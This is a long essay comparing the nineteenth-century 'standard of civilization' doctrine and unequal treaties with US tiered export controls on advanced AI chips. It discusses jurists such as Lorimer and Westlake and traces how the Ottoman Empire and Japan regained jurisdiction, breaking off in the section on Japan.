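# The Standard of Civilization in International Law and Tiered Access to Advanced AI

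## The two regimes in outline and why they are compared

The standard of civilization was a doctrine of nineteenth-century international law that gave a state full legal rights only if European jurists and governments judged that its institutions met European standards. Europeans judged that the institutions of China, Japan, Siam and the Ottoman Empire fell below this standard. These states kept their own rulers, but for decades treaties denied them some powers of government.

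In January 2025 the United States issued a rule that sorted every country by how freely it could buy the chips used for advanced artificial intelligence. Close allies could buy almost without limit, most other countries could buy up to a cap, and countries under an American arms embargo could buy almost none. The United States announced four months later that it would not enforce the rule, and repealed most of it in November 2026, but a buyer's country still helps determine whether a sale needs American permission. Shivam Kumar's *Rationed Intelligence* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) places the rule in a longer history of powerful states dividing other countries into the trusted and the restricted without asking them. The standard of civilization is the best-known case of such sorting in international law, which makes it the natural comparison for the chip rules.

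### What partial recognition cost a state

In nineteenth-century international law, a sovereign state answered to no other government. Its courts tried offences on its soil, whoever committed them, with exceptions for people such as diplomats. It set its own import duties and made treaties as the legal equal of any other state, and its consent counted when states made general rules. To gain this position, a government outside Europe had to rule its territory effectively and also be recognized. Recognition is the act by which existing states accept another, fully or in part, as a member of the legal order. The existing members were European states and the states that European settlers had founded in the Americas.

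The idea that some peoples stood outside international law was fairly recent. According to an essay published by Haus der Kulturen der Welt, a Berlin arts centre, writers of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries derived the law of nations from natural law, which they took to bind all humankind. By the end of the nineteenth century, jurists were describing it as a product of European culture that governed relations only among "civilized" states. Europeans still held the excluded peoples to its rules, though those peoples had no part in making them. When China tried to suppress the opium trade, Britain went to war and claimed that the war was lawful. No Africans were present at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, which set the terms for opening Africa to commerce.

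Nobody could seriously deny that China and Japan had civilizations, so Europeans called them semi-civilized and considered them fit to sign treaties but not to try Europeans in their courts. The treaties show the disadvantages of this status. Craven (2005), in *What Happened to Unequal Treaties?*, describes the agreements that Western powers made with China from 1842, Siam from 1855 and Japan from 1858, and finds them much alike. They opened named seaports to foreign trade, removed foreigners from the jurisdiction of local courts and fixed import duties.

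Extraterritoriality exempted foreigners from local courts. A British merchant accused of assault in Shanghai went before a British consular court, and a Chinese trader who wanted to sue him had to do so there too. In 1926 an international commission on the system in China listed its defects. A defendant could not bring a counterclaim against a foreign plaintiff. Appeals often lay only to a court in the foreigner's home country. A case involving foreigners of several nationalities also involved several nations' courts. The consuls who sat as judges lacked training. Foreigners also generally escaped Chinese laws on traffic, taxation and the press.

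The treaties fixed import duties at a flat 5 per cent in China and 3 per cent in Siam. Japan's treaties set four classes of duty, from nothing on books and gold to 35 per cent on liquor, with most goods at 5 per cent. None of the three could raise its duties to collect more revenue or protect a young industry without the consent of the powers that had signed. Most of the treaties had no end date, and most contained a most-favoured-nation clause, which gave every signatory power any privilege that one of them obtained. Craven notes that this made renegotiation very hard, because a concession from one power meant little while the others held out. Japan called it an "empty gesture" when the United States agreed in 1928 to give up its treaty limits on Chinese tariffs.

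Agreements of this kind are known as unequal treaties. They were usually signed under threat and gave one side privileges, such as extraterritoriality and fixed tariffs, without granting the same to the other. The imbalance was explicit in the text. A Chinese merchant in London had no Chinese consul to try him and paid whatever duty Parliament had set. Some lawyers object that the label is empty, since every treaty is lopsided in some respect and no one can say how much imbalance is too much, but this objection is stronger against loose uses of the term than against treaties as openly unequal as these. Several of the privileges were older than the nineteenth century. The capitulations, the grants and treaties that gave Europeans extraterritoriality in the Ottoman Empire, already provided for consular courts and most-favoured-nation treatment in the seventeenth century. Craven finds the East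 Asian treaties unusual for their open lack of reciprocity, the number of powers that signed them and those powers' readiness to act together.

Western governments justified all this by pointing to the local legal systems, which used torture, punished groups for one member's offence and had corrupt officials. In 1929 the United States gave China a more modest defence, that the two countries' customs and courts differed and Americans did better under the law they knew. Craven is rightly unpersuaded. Respect for difference would have applied in both directions, and it does not explain the tariffs, or why foreign consuls at Shanghai came to hear disputes that involved no foreigner. It also does not fit how the powers came to treat their privileges, as something they might give up once the other state had reformed its law and administration. HKW's essay describes the same promise in general terms,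 that a non-European state could win sovereignty by meeting the standard.

### Why advanced AI depends on a few kinds of chip

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers repeatedly as the model processes huge quantities of text, images or other data. This takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, most of which can run in parallel. An ordinary processor handles a few operations at a time, whereas an AI chip carries out thousands, and developers link tens of thousands of these chips in a single data centre. Serving a finished model to millions of users takes the same hardware. A country without enough of it cannot train a competitive model or run one at scale on its own soil.

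Very few companies supply these chips. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025. Nvidia, an American company, accounted for about half of the units and more than 66 per cent of the computing capacity in use. Its H100, the flagship chip of 2022, cost about $34,000.

Nvidia designs chips but does not manufacture them. A leading AI chip needs a logic die, which does the calculating, and stacks of very fast memory, which are joined to the die by an advanced packaging process. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes nearly all the leading logic dies, mainly in Taiwan, and also does the packaging. Epoch AI reports that the memory comes from three firms: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. It also found that four American designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90 per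 cent of the world's supply of this packaging and memory in 2025, measured by value. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A government that controls any one of these stages can stop the finished chip from being made.

A trained model's weights are the numbers inside it. RAND, an American research institute, defines them as all the learnable parameters that training produces, and treats them as the core of a model's capabilities. Anyone who has the computer file containing the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's help, and the file can cross borders undetected. Some developers release open-weight models, which means they publish the weights. Others keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send questions to the model over the internet.

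A country can therefore have AI in different senses. Its citizens may use a foreign company's service, its firms may hold a model's weights and run it domestically, or it may own enough chips to train models itself. American controls have mainly restricted chips. The January 2025 rule also covered the weights of the most capable unpublished models. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) pointed out that no model at the time reached the rule's threshold. The government dropped the control on weights in November 2026.

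### How an export licence works

An export control is a rule that requires permission before certain goods, software or technology can leave a country or pass from one foreign buyer to another. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the controls on AI chips. A company that wants to sell abroad must identify the item on a published control list, then establish where it is going, who will use it and for what. The answers determine whether the company may simply ship, may ship under a standing exception with conditions, or must apply for a licence.

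BIS decides each kind of application under a stated policy. It normally grants a licence under a presumption of approval and refuses one under a presumption of denial. Case-by-case review falls between the two. These policies can change quickly. In January 2026 BIS moved some powerful chips bound for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. BIS can also approve a buyer in advance as a validated end user, which may receive controlled chips without a new licence each time as long as it meets security and reporting conditions.

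The applicant is a company. The buyer's government is not a party to the decision, even though the decision may depend on how Washington has classified the buyer's country. Völkerrechtsblog's article stresses that the 2025 rule gave countries in its middle group no international forum in which to contest their classification, no right to an explanation and no appeal. BIS invited public comments, but Kumar does not think foreign governments could use them to challenge the basic premises of the ranking.

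The US government cites security as the reason for its rules. The preamble to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) warns that advanced models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. It also predicts large benefits in fields such as medicine and education where trustworthy organisations run the models under secure conditions. The bureau's announcement of the latest rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), gives the narrower purpose of stopping buyers from getting around existing restrictions by renting computing power in third countries.

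### How Washington controls chips made in Taiwan

Most of the chips never pass through an American port, so an export control that covered only goods leaving those ports would do little here. The United States closes this gap with the foreign direct product rule, under which it claims jurisdiction over goods made abroad with American technology.

Suppose a Taiwanese factory makes an advanced AI chip for a buyer in Malaysia, and no American company takes part in the sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* set two conditions for bringing the chip under American law. The first, which concerns how the chip was made, is met if the chip is the direct product of listed software or technology under US control, such as a design program. It is also met if the factory, or any equipment essential to production there, is itself the direct product of listed American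 software or technology. Practically every advanced chip meets this condition because the whole industry uses American design software and machinery. Even ASML's machines contain important American parts.

The other condition is the chip's destination. Before 2025 the rule applied only to listed groups of countries and to companies with headquarters in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. The January 2025 rule, whose operative text is preserved in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) document *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), replaced that list with any destination in the world. BIS kept this worldwide reach when it repealed most of the rest of the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the November 2026 changes.

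So the chip in the example is subject to American law. Whether it also needs a licence depends on the destination and the buyer. Chips going to Malaysia have generally needed one since 19 November 2026, because BIS regards the country as a likely route for diversion, in which controlled chips, or the use of them, are passed on to a buyer who is not allowed to have them.

The United States enforces the foreign direct product rule through its leverage over companies, since its officials cannot stop a shipment at a factory in Taiwan. A firm that breaks the rule risks being put on the Entity List, which means others may supply it with American-controlled goods only under licence. Völkerrechtsblog's article argues that chip companies comply because losing American software, customers and services would ruin most of them, not because they accept a legal duty to obey. Lawyers call the rule's reach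 "extraterritorial", which is easily confused with nineteenth-century extraterritoriality, the exemption of foreigners from the law of the place where they were. The rule instead applies American law to goods in places that other states govern.

### The question

Both regimes rank states by criteria that the ranked states did not set, and both offer more to those who conform. A government in Tokyo or Bangkok in the 1880s could hope to regain control of its courts and tariffs by remaking its law on European lines. Under the 2025 rule, a country in the middle group could double its cap on chips by reaching an agreement with Washington, and the Carnegie Endowment's analysis described the rule as an attempt to make AI exports a standing means of extracting concessions. In each case, the powers that set the criteria also judged whether other states met them, and had an interest in the result.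 The question is whether the second practice repeats the first, or whether such resemblances would appear wherever a strong state controls something that others want.

The standard of civilization withheld legal standing, while export controls withhold a good. A country that cannot buy Nvidia's best chips still tries foreigners in its own courts, sets its own tariffs and votes in the United Nations. International law has also long allowed states to control what leaves their territory, as Kumar concedes. But Kumar argues that when one state rations the basic equipment of a modern economy according to its own security preferences, it undermines sovereign equality, the principle in Article 2(1) of the UN Charter that all states have the same legal standing. The comparison depends largely on whether a good can matter so much that legal equality is worth little without it.

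Comparing the two regimes requires knowing how nineteenth-century jurists sorted states, and what a state had to do, and for how long, before the powers agreed that it qualified. It also requires knowing who falls into each group under the American rules and what has moved a country up. These details show how far the two regimes are alike. Whether the ranking is defensible is a separate question, since a practice could closely resemble the old standard and still have good reasons behind it, or differ from it in every important respect and be unjust anyway.

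## How nineteenth-century lawyers decided which states were civilized

Lawyers set out the standard of civilization in textbooks, largely by describing what European governments already did. No legislature or conference enacted it. The lawyers agreed that only civilized states enjoyed the full benefit of international law, but disagreed about what civilization was, and sometimes about which states had it.

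Henry Wheaton, an American diplomat whose *Elements of International Law* first appeared in 1836, denied that a single law of nations bound the whole world. He thought public law applied, with slight exceptions, only to the civilized and Christian peoples of Europe and to peoples of European origin elsewhere. His test therefore depended on religion and descent as much as on institutions. Lai (2014), in *Sovereignty and "Civilization"*, argues that later jurists replaced Christianity with civilization because they needed a more universal value once European trade and diplomacy reached regions where few people were Christian. Chinese officials learned the law from a translation of Wheaton that the American missionary W. A. P. Martin published in 1864. Yang, in a thesis on the translation, credits it with a crucial role in bringing late imperial China into the Western legal system.

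William Edward Hall, an English jurist whom his colleagues cited constantly by the 1890s, gave a cultural reason for distinguishing civilized states from others. He considered international law a product of modern Europe's particular civilization, and so artificial that countries with a different civilization could not be presumed to understand it. An outside state therefore had to do something that plainly amounted to accepting the law as a whole. Hall thought that exchanging permanent embassies did not prove acceptance, but Lai also quotes him as doubting that "an express act of accession" was necessary. This left governments in places such as Tehran or Bangkok without a clear account of what would be enough.

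### Lorimer's three degrees of recognition

James Lorimer, a professor at Edinburgh, published the most elaborate scheme in 1883. He divided humanity into civilized, barbarous and savage peoples and assigned each a degree of recognition.

- Civilized states received "plenary political recognition". These were the states of Europe, their colonies so far as people of European descent lived there, and the independent states of the Americas.
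- Barbarous states received partial political recognition. Lorimer named the Ottoman Empire, Persia, the other separate states of Central Asia, China, Siam and Japan.
- Savage peoples, by which he meant everyone else, received "natural, or mere human recognition".

Fully recognized states trusted one another with their citizens and normally accepted one another's laws and court judgments. They did not extend this trust to partially recognized states. Britain accepted that Chinese law governed Chinese subjects in China, but kept its own courts there for British subjects. Except for the Ottoman Empire, partially recognized states also had no seat when the powers met to settle general questions. Lorimer found this exclusion hard to defend. He asked on what principle of justice the powers could stop China from bringing its grievance over the opium trade before other nations, and he thought trade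 alone gave partially recognized states a claim to some voice.

Lorimer was much harsher toward "savage" peoples. He thought natural law covered them but the law of nations did not. If a civilized nation could do nothing for such a people, he thought it should leave them alone. If it could help, it acquired a right and a duty of guardianship, and could override the people's own wishes on the theory that they would share their guardian's wishes once they were civilized. The main limit he put on this power was its cost to the guardian. He complained that the money Britain spent in one month of its 1879 war against the Zulus would have endowed Scotland's learned institutions, and that endowing them would have done more for civilization.

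Lorimer insisted that a state had a right to full recognition, and not merely as a courtesy, if it had the will and the power to reciprocate by treating other states as it asked them to treat it. He judged the will to reciprocate largely by religion, though he did not require Christianity. Lai reads him as making Christianity the only way to qualify, which overstates the point, since Lorimer approvingly quoted a colleague who found nearly every moral precept of the Christian scriptures in the Chinese classics. However, he regarded Islam as a creed that could never accept other faiths as equals. He wrote that even a sincere Ottoman constitution would have changed nothing, because the Koran would still have stood behind it. No reform could satisfy this objection, and it was hard to reconcile with his own list, which gave partial political recognition to several Muslim states.

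Lorimer was more hopeful about Japan. He wrote that if it kept up its rate of progress for another twenty years, the powers might have to decide whether it was entitled to full recognition.

Lorimer also saw a difficulty in his own method and asked whether Europeans were right to judge a nation of another "ethnical group" by how nearly it approached European ideas of an organized community, when it might have worthy ideals of its own. He answered that all peoples shared a common ethical nature, which supplied an absolute standard. But he could apply that standard only through the judgment of people like himself, and his treatment of Islam shows how little it protected other peoples from European bias. Simpson (2016), in *James Lorimer and the Character of Sovereigns*, describes Lorimer's work as a textbook that nobody could write today and as international law's "uncivilized unconscious".

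### Westlake's test of government

John Westlake, professor of international law at Cambridge, proposed a more practical test in 1894, based on government rather than on people's mental and moral character or domestic habits. He wrote that when Europeans came among the peoples of America or Africa, somebody had to provide a government. That government had to let the Europeans carry on the complex life they had known at home, prevent rival European powers from disturbing that life by fighting over the same land, and keep the native population at least as secure and well off as before. In his view, native peoples counted as civilized in international law only if they could provide such a government themselves.

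Westlake's test is a considerable improvement on Lorimer's. It concerned what a government could do, which an observer could at least investigate, and it included the natives' own welfare. Westlake also ruled out rejecting a people for its beliefs. Yet a people who kept good order among themselves and harmed nobody could still fail because they had no institutions for protecting mining claims or settling disputes between foreign merchants. The local government had to meet these needs even though the arrival of Europeans had created them.

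Westlake thought this unavoidable because nobody could stop white settlers from coming where there was land to farm, ore to mine, trade to develop or even sport to enjoy. He answered the objection that Europeans ought to stay out by arguing that keeping them out would itself require a government on the spot. The argument is weak because a people may govern themselves well and still be unable to hold off armed settlers. Westlake treated this inability as a reason to hand the government to the settlers' own state.

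Westlake thought the Asian empires passed the test of civilization because they kept order by their own force and could protect foreigners living under a separate legal system. Such countries, he wrote, "must be recognised as being civilised, though with other civilisations than ours". Because they passed, European states made treaties with them, observed the laws of war in fighting them, and regarded their territory as held by the same kind of title as European territory. A European power could take Chinese land by conquest or cession, but could not claim it by discovery or occupation, as if it had no sovereign.

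Most African peoples had no such protection. Westlake held that a chief could grant only rights that he and his people understood and exercised, which might include property in land but not sovereignty in the European sense. His example was an 1890 agreement in which Umtasa, the ruler of Manica in southern Africa, purportedly gave the British South Africa Company the right to run banks, mint coin, build tramways and supply telephone services throughout his country. Westlake dismissed this as jargon to which the chief could not have given intelligent consent. He preferred an 1889 treaty in which the Makololo chiefs of what is now Malawi promised peace and access for British traders, and agreed not to cede land to any other power without British consent. His reasoning exposed a fraudulent bargain, but it also meant that no African chief's refusal could prevent a European state from acquiring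 sovereignty under rules that the European states had made for one another.

To gain full membership, a country whose government passed this test also had to share the civilization that Westlake thought common to Europe and America. He described this civilization largely from the viewpoint of an educated traveller, who found monogamous marriage, similar civil and criminal laws and the same sciences everywhere and did not feel a stranger in the schools or law courts. States that shared it accepted one another's courts as good enough for their own citizens. Westlake gave the example of Van Bokkelen, an American whom Haiti had imprisoned for debt. A Haitian could have won release by assigning his property to his creditors, but Haitian law apparently closed that procedure to foreigners. The United States intervened and obtained Van Bokkelen's release, on the principle that he deserved the same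 remedy as a Haitian. In China, an American consular court would have heard the case against him from the start.

Westlake wrote that Europeans in Asia "would not feel safe under the local administration of justice" even if they were sure of its integrity, because it could not have the machinery to protect interests that came from a foreign civilization. A Siamese court could be fair and still fail the test because it had no law of bankruptcy or limited companies that a European merchant would recognize. The test also depended on the foreigners' confidence, which a reforming government might influence but could not control. Westlake declined to say whether Japan still needed consular courts, in the same year that Britain signed a treaty to give them up.

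### Oppenheim and the hard cases

By 1905 Lassa Oppenheim, a German-born jurist working in England, had reduced the requirements for joining the "Family of Nations" to three. The state had to be civilized and in constant contact with existing members. It had to agree, expressly or tacitly, to follow international law. And the existing members had to agree, expressly or tacitly, to admit it.

Oppenheim said that a state's civilization need not be Christian, as long as it enabled the state and its people to understand the principles of international law and act on them. This test was imprecise, and although he doubted whether Persia, Siam, China, Korea and Abyssinia met it, he did not say which principles they had failed to follow. He also wrote that their admission depended "entirely upon their own efforts", which contradicts his requirement that existing members consent. Members dealt with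 outsiders at their discretion. He wrote that Christian morality ought to guide them, but that their practice was often "arbitrary and barbarous".

The disagreements are easiest to see in the states that did not fit neatly anywhere.

| State | Lorimer, 1883 | Westlake, 1894 | Oppenheim, 1905 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ottoman Empire | Barbarous; its admission in 1856 had turned out badly | Inside the European political system but still under consular courts, an "anomaly" | A member since 1856 |
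| Japan | Barbarous, perhaps ready for full recognition in twenty years | Civilized in its own way, and admitted to part of the law | A full member and a great power |
| China | Barbarous | Civilized in its own way, and admitted to part of the law | Doubtful; inside for some purposes and outside for others |
| Abyssinia | Not named | Outside, although Christian | Doubtful, although Christian |
| Liberia | Not named | A member | A member |

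In the Treaty of Paris of 1856, the European powers declared that the Ottoman Empire would share in the public law of Europe, but they kept their consular courts there. So a state could attend congresses as a member but could not try a Frenchman for theft in its own capital. Westlake's explanation was that human institutions "shade off from one to another". He also stated a general rule that the society of states could admit an outsider to only some parts of its law.

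Oppenheim's list also included the Congo Free State, which he dated from the Berlin Conference of 1884–85 and called a state "of quite a unique character". King Leopold II of Belgium ruled this colony as his personal possession, and in 1885 he controlled very little of it. Yet Oppenheim was not sure that Siam belonged, although it had an old monarchy, a working administration and decades of treaty relations. This is difficult to explain by any general test of government, and the obvious difference is that Europeans ran the Congo.

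### Gong's five requirements

The best-known attempt to find order in this material is a book that Gerrit Gong, a scholar of international relations, published in 1984. Fidler (2001), in *The Return of the Standard of Civilization*, explains that Gong saw the standard as an answer to two problems. Western governments wanted to protect their citizens' lives, liberty and property in countries with very different laws. They also needed some way to decide which of those countries had legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and duties under international law. Lyndel Prott's review *The Standard of 'Civilization'* (1987) sets out the five requirements that Gong drew up for the doctrine in its developed form:

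- The state guaranteed basic rights, above all to foreigners. These were life, dignity and property, with freedom of travel, commerce and religion.
- It had an organized administration that ran with some efficiency and could provide for the country's defence.
- It followed generally accepted international law, including the laws of war. At home it kept courts, codes and published laws that gave justice to foreigners and natives alike.
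- It maintained permanent channels for diplomacy.
- It broadly conformed to the customs of "civilized" society, which excluded slavery, polygamy and suttee, the burning of widows.

No treaty ever listed these requirements. Gong reconstructed them long afterwards, and Fidler counts six because he separates respect for international law from the domestic courts. The powers could write conditions down when they chose. Westlake noted that the 1878 Treaty of Berlin, which recognized the independence of Serbia, Romania and Montenegro, provided for religious freedom in all three. The Asian states had no equivalent document telling them what would earn full membership, so a Persian minister negotiating in 1880 had no such text to cite.

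Some requirements were also easier to check than others. Anyone could check whether a government had published a criminal code, but whether its administration was efficient enough was a matter of degree, and "conformity to custom" could cover almost anything. Linklater (2016), in *The 'Standard of Civilisation' in World Politics*, gives an example from a dinner that the British foreign secretary held in August 1872 for a Japanese diplomatic mission. The guests made a very favourable impression by wearing European clothes, which their hosts took as a sign that they were at least "semi-civilised". A Swedish diplomat remarked on how cultured they were for "Easterners". European dress was not a condition of sovereignty, but the officials who formed these impressions worked for the governments that would decide on Japan's treaties.

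Existing members did not have to meet the requirements. Slavery supposedly marked a country as uncivilized, yet the United States was a full member while slavery was legal across the American South, until 1865. Westlake held that a new state that broke away from an old one within the European and American world became a member automatically and could not refuse. If a South American republic had corrupt courts and a collapsing government, its neighbours would complain about particular injustices without questioning its status. Prott reports that Gong acknowledged the logic was circular. The standard consisted of liberal European norms, so a country that followed other norms was uncivilized by definition.

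### Who applied the test

Governments judged which states were civilized. Their foreign ministries decided whether to recognize a state and on what terms, relying on reports from their diplomats and consuls abroad, and negotiators then wrote the result into treaties. A state that thought it had qualified could not appeal, because no international tribunal existed to hear its case.

Lorimer acknowledged more frankly than his colleagues that each government decided both what statehood required and whether a community met those requirements. A government could therefore, he wrote, "twist both facts and law to the gratification of its passions or its prejudices". He contrasted this with a prize court, which ruled on ships captured in war. A foreign government could protest a prize court's judgment through diplomatic channels, but an unrecognized community had no such channels and could contest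 a decision against it only by force. Lorimer hoped that legal science would leave less room for abuse by defining statehood, but he saw no complete cure without an international legislature.

China and Japan were better placed because they had treaties and exchanged diplomats with the powers, so they could at least complain. But each complaint about consular courts went to a government whose citizens benefited from them. Persuading one government also did not bind the others, because each government legally decided on recognition for itself. The great powers could shorten the process by acting together, as several did when they recognized Romania in 1880. Lorimer observed that small states were generally glad to follow their lead.

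Other writers accepted the lack of procedure and built it into their doctrine. Lai has collected several examples. Thomas Lawrence, an English jurist, thought it impossible to say exactly how civilized a state had to be, and left each case to "the powers who have to deal with it". He required acceptance by all the existing members or by the most important of them, which included Britain. Thomas Walker, another English writer, required "regular recognition" but did not define it. He had made civilization the foundation of international law, yet he called it a "purely relative" term.

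### Whether there was a standard at all

Scholars disagree about how to interpret the standard. Gong treats it as a real rule whose content changed over time. Martti Koskenniemi, a Finnish historian of international law, denies that a stable standard ever existed. Antony Anghie, a legal scholar who studies empire, argues that the doctrine of sovereignty itself developed through Europe's dealings with the peoples it colonized.

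The jurists' texts give Gong a fair amount of support. Lorimer and Westlake had very different philosophies, but both made the treatment of foreigners in court the practical boundary between partial and full membership. The categories also had consequences specific enough to argue about, such as Westlake's rule that nobody could acquire Chinese territory by occupation. Fidler adds that Western powers believed the standard was part of customary international law, the body of rules that states follow because they regard them as binding. This belief suggests that they thought they needed a reason to refuse a state full membership, which the state could then try to remove. It does not prove that they applied the standard fairly.

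Lai thinks Gong set out the requirements too clearly, which gave the impression of an orderly procedure in which a state met the conditions and was then admitted. The jurists never produced such a list themselves. Lai, following Koskenniemi, explains that European diplomats negotiated each country's position separately, for practical reasons of the moment, so no common rule lay behind the results. The vagueness was useful because a power could offer the prospect of equality to one state, withhold it from another and describe both decisions as applying a principle.

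Lorimer's remark about twisting facts and law is strong evidence for this view, because he wanted recognition to be a matter of right. The Ottoman and Congolese cases support it too. The evidence is weaker on consular courts, where the jurists consistently had in mind courts and commercial laws under which a foreign merchant could expect to keep his property and enforce his contracts. That standard was vague in borderline cases, but so are many legal standards that courts apply every day, such as "reasonable care". The more serious problem is that the treaty powers, unlike judges, were parties to the cases they decided. Koskenniemi's argument would be much weaker if someone else had decided when Siam's courts were good enough.

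Lai takes a position between the two. He argues that the jurists failed to establish a standard of civilization but created a way of talking about one that justified colonial rule. This way of talking also gave excluded governments a reason to hope and a vocabulary they could use for their own ends, which Japan did far more skilfully than China.

Anghie argues that jurists formed the doctrine of sovereignty while explaining why non-European peoples lacked it. On the usual account, Europeans worked out sovereignty among themselves and later extended it to others. As Fidler summarizes one part of Anghie's argument, jurists first asserted a gap between the civilized and the uncivilized and then devised techniques for closing it. Westlake's test fits this argument well because it derives the capacity for sovereignty from what Europeans needed when they settled abroad. Lorimer, too, began his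 account of recognition with a chapter on race. *A Conceptual History of Recognition* similarly concludes that, among British writers generally, recognition served to rank political communities and helped those at the top exploit those at the bottom.

Westlake's discussion of India is perhaps the most telling passage for Anghie, because in it a jurist describes legal doctrine changing to fit colonial rule and then defends the outcome. Britain had made treaties with Indian princes as separate rulers, but by the 1890s it treated their states as parts of its empire. Westlake admitted that Britain's promises had lost much of their original force. He said that the relationship had changed from international to imperial by imperceptible steps, and that theories of sovereignty had helped to hide the change.

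Still, the colonial encounter does not explain all of the doctrine, because European lawyers were also used to inequality among states within Europe. When Westlake explained how a state could be partly sovereign, he used the examples of the Holy Roman Empire, the German Empire of his own day, and Bulgaria, which had its own government under Ottoman overlordship. He also showed at length how the great powers had settled the affairs of smaller European states without consulting them.

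A further difficulty for Anghie's account of positivism is that Lorimer, who drew the sharpest line between civilized and uncivilized states, was not a positivist. Anghie calls this distinction a central feature of positivism, which derived international law from the will and practice of states instead of from natural law. The historian Charles Alexandrowicz had already blamed positivism in 1973 for shrinking international law to a European club. The connection makes sense, because if law comes from the practice of a particular group of states, outsiders have no claim to it until the group admits them. But Lorimer believed in natural law and still ranked humanity. The Institut de Droit International's *James Lorimer* (2017) describes his approach to law as alien to the utilitarian and positivist thinking that prevailed in Britain. Gong had made a related objection to Alexandrowicz, that ideas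 of civilization were centuries older than positivism. He also doubted whether a universal family of nations had ever existed outside the theorists' books.

Some caution about the labels is sensible. *The Invention of a Tradition*, an article about Westlake and the Berlin Conference, reports the legal scholar David Kennedy's argument that twentieth-century lawyers largely invented the nineteenth century they thought they had left behind, including its preoccupation with positivism and natural law. Lai also objects, reasonably, that Anghie infers the jurists' motives from the consequences of their work, but this does not change what those consequences were.

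Anghie could be right about where the doctrine came from whether Gong or Koskenniemi is right about how it worked. Their dispute is narrower, and the historical record can help settle it. If the standard was a real rule, states that rebuilt their courts and legal codes should have recovered their jurisdiction roughly when they finished. If it was a cover for bargaining, the dates of recovery should follow wars, alliances and what each government could offer in return.

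## How states tried to qualify, and how long it took

The states that sought admission went through much the same steps, although the powers never published a procedure. A government signed a treaty that exempted foreigners from the jurisdiction of its courts. Years later it asked for that jurisdiction back, and the powers told it what was wrong with its law. It rewrote the law and asked again. The governments whose citizens benefited from the exemption then decided whether the new law was good enough.

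The Ottoman Empire, Japan, Siam and China all eventually regained their jurisdiction, but it took Japan about four decades and China a century.

| State | Exemption of foreigners began | Exemption ended | Years | Control of tariffs regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ottoman Empire, later Turkey | Sixteenth century; admission to Europe's public law in 1856 | 1923 | 67 from admission | 1929 |
| Japan | 1858 | 1899 | 41 | 1911 |
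| Siam | 1855 | 1938 | 83 | 1927, with limits on duties on some British goods |
| China | 1843 | 1943 | 100 | 1929–30 |

The end dates for the courts come from *A Victorian Embarrassment*, a history of the British debate over extraterritoriality, and they simplify what happened. Japan's date (1899) is the year its new treaties took effect, while the dates for Turkey (1923) and China (1943) are the years they signed theirs. Siam had recovered most of its jurisdiction well before 1938, and a few European states kept their rights in China on paper until 1946 or 1947.

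China's starting date is also open to argument. Its 1842 peace treaty with Britain opened ports, but British subjects were exempted from Chinese courts by trade regulations the following year. Lam (2024), in *The Gentle Civilizer of the Far East*, puts the real turning point in 1860, because the Chinese text of the 1842 treaty still let the Qing court fit the settlement into its own view of the world. That is a good reason to doubt that 1842 changed how the court saw itself, but it does not affect the count of years, since Chinese courts had formally lost the power to punish British offenders by 1843.

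### The Ottoman Empire

Sultans first granted the capitulations from a position of strength, notably to the king of France in 1536, but by the nineteenth century Europeans treated them as rights. At the end of the Crimean War in 1856, Britain, France and Austria wanted the Ottoman Empire to be a solid barrier against Russia, so they gave it a legal status no non-Christian state had received before. In Article VII of the Treaty of Paris, six monarchs declared the Ottoman government "admitted to participate in the advantages of the public law" of Europe and promised to respect the empire's independence and territory.

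The sultan had issued a reform decree a few weeks earlier, under pressure from European ambassadors. In the extract on World History Commons, he promised to reform the prisons and abolish "everything that resembles torture", which answered one of the Europeans' standard complaints.

At the peace congress the grand vizier, Ali Pasha, argued that extraterritoriality created "a multiplicity of Governments within the Government" and made improvement impossible. The delegates agreed that there was a problem and promised a conference in Constantinople to deal with it, but they never held one. They also made any change depend on Ottoman legal reform, which Ali Pasha had argued the capitulations were obstructing. His argument had some merit, because consuls protected many local people as well as their own citizens. Each passport they gave a resident took that person out of the courts that the sultan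 was supposed to be improving, and a British diplomat complained in 1855 that his colleagues handed passports out much too freely.

The empire still made substantial legal reforms. It had adopted a commercial code on the French model in 1850, and it added a penal code in 1858 and new state courts in the 1860s. It let foreigners own land from 1867 and introduced a constitution in 1876. Britain responded mainly by improving its own court in the empire, sending trained judges to a new British Supreme Court in Constantinople in 1857. In a commercial treaty of 1861, the sultan confirmed most British privileges "now and for ever".

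Europeans had some grounds for doubting the reforms. In 1854, even a *Times* correspondent who deplored the capitulations called the Turkish courts "execrable". Sultan Abdülhamid II later suspended the constitution within two years of its adoption. But the powers did not say how much improvement would be enough, and they never held the conference where they might have done so.

War eventually ended the capitulations. When Italy made peace in 1912 after seizing Libya, it agreed to give up its commercial privileges, but only so far as other powers did the same. The Ottoman government cancelled all the capitulations in 1914, while the European powers were fighting one another. Even Germany, its new ally, protested. The victorious Allies restored them in the Treaty of Sèvres in 1920. Turkish nationalists rejected that treaty, defeated the Greek army and negotiated a new peace at Lausanne, where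 the Allies accepted the abolition of the capitulations "in every respect".

Turkey made only small concessions in return. It agreed to employ some European legal advisers for at least five years and to hold its import duties steady for about as long. In 1926 it adopted a civil code based on Switzerland's, so the most thorough westernization of Turkish law came three years after the powers had given up their courts.

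### Japan

Japan's trouble with consular courts began soon after the treaties of 1858. In November 1860 Michael Moss, a young British trader, shot and seriously wounded a Japanese guard while resisting arrest for breaking local hunting laws. The British consular court fined him, and the authorities deported him. Rutherford Alcock, the British minister, tried to add three months in prison, but the Supreme Court of Hong Kong overturned the sentence. British merchants in Yokohama organized a collection to pay the fine.

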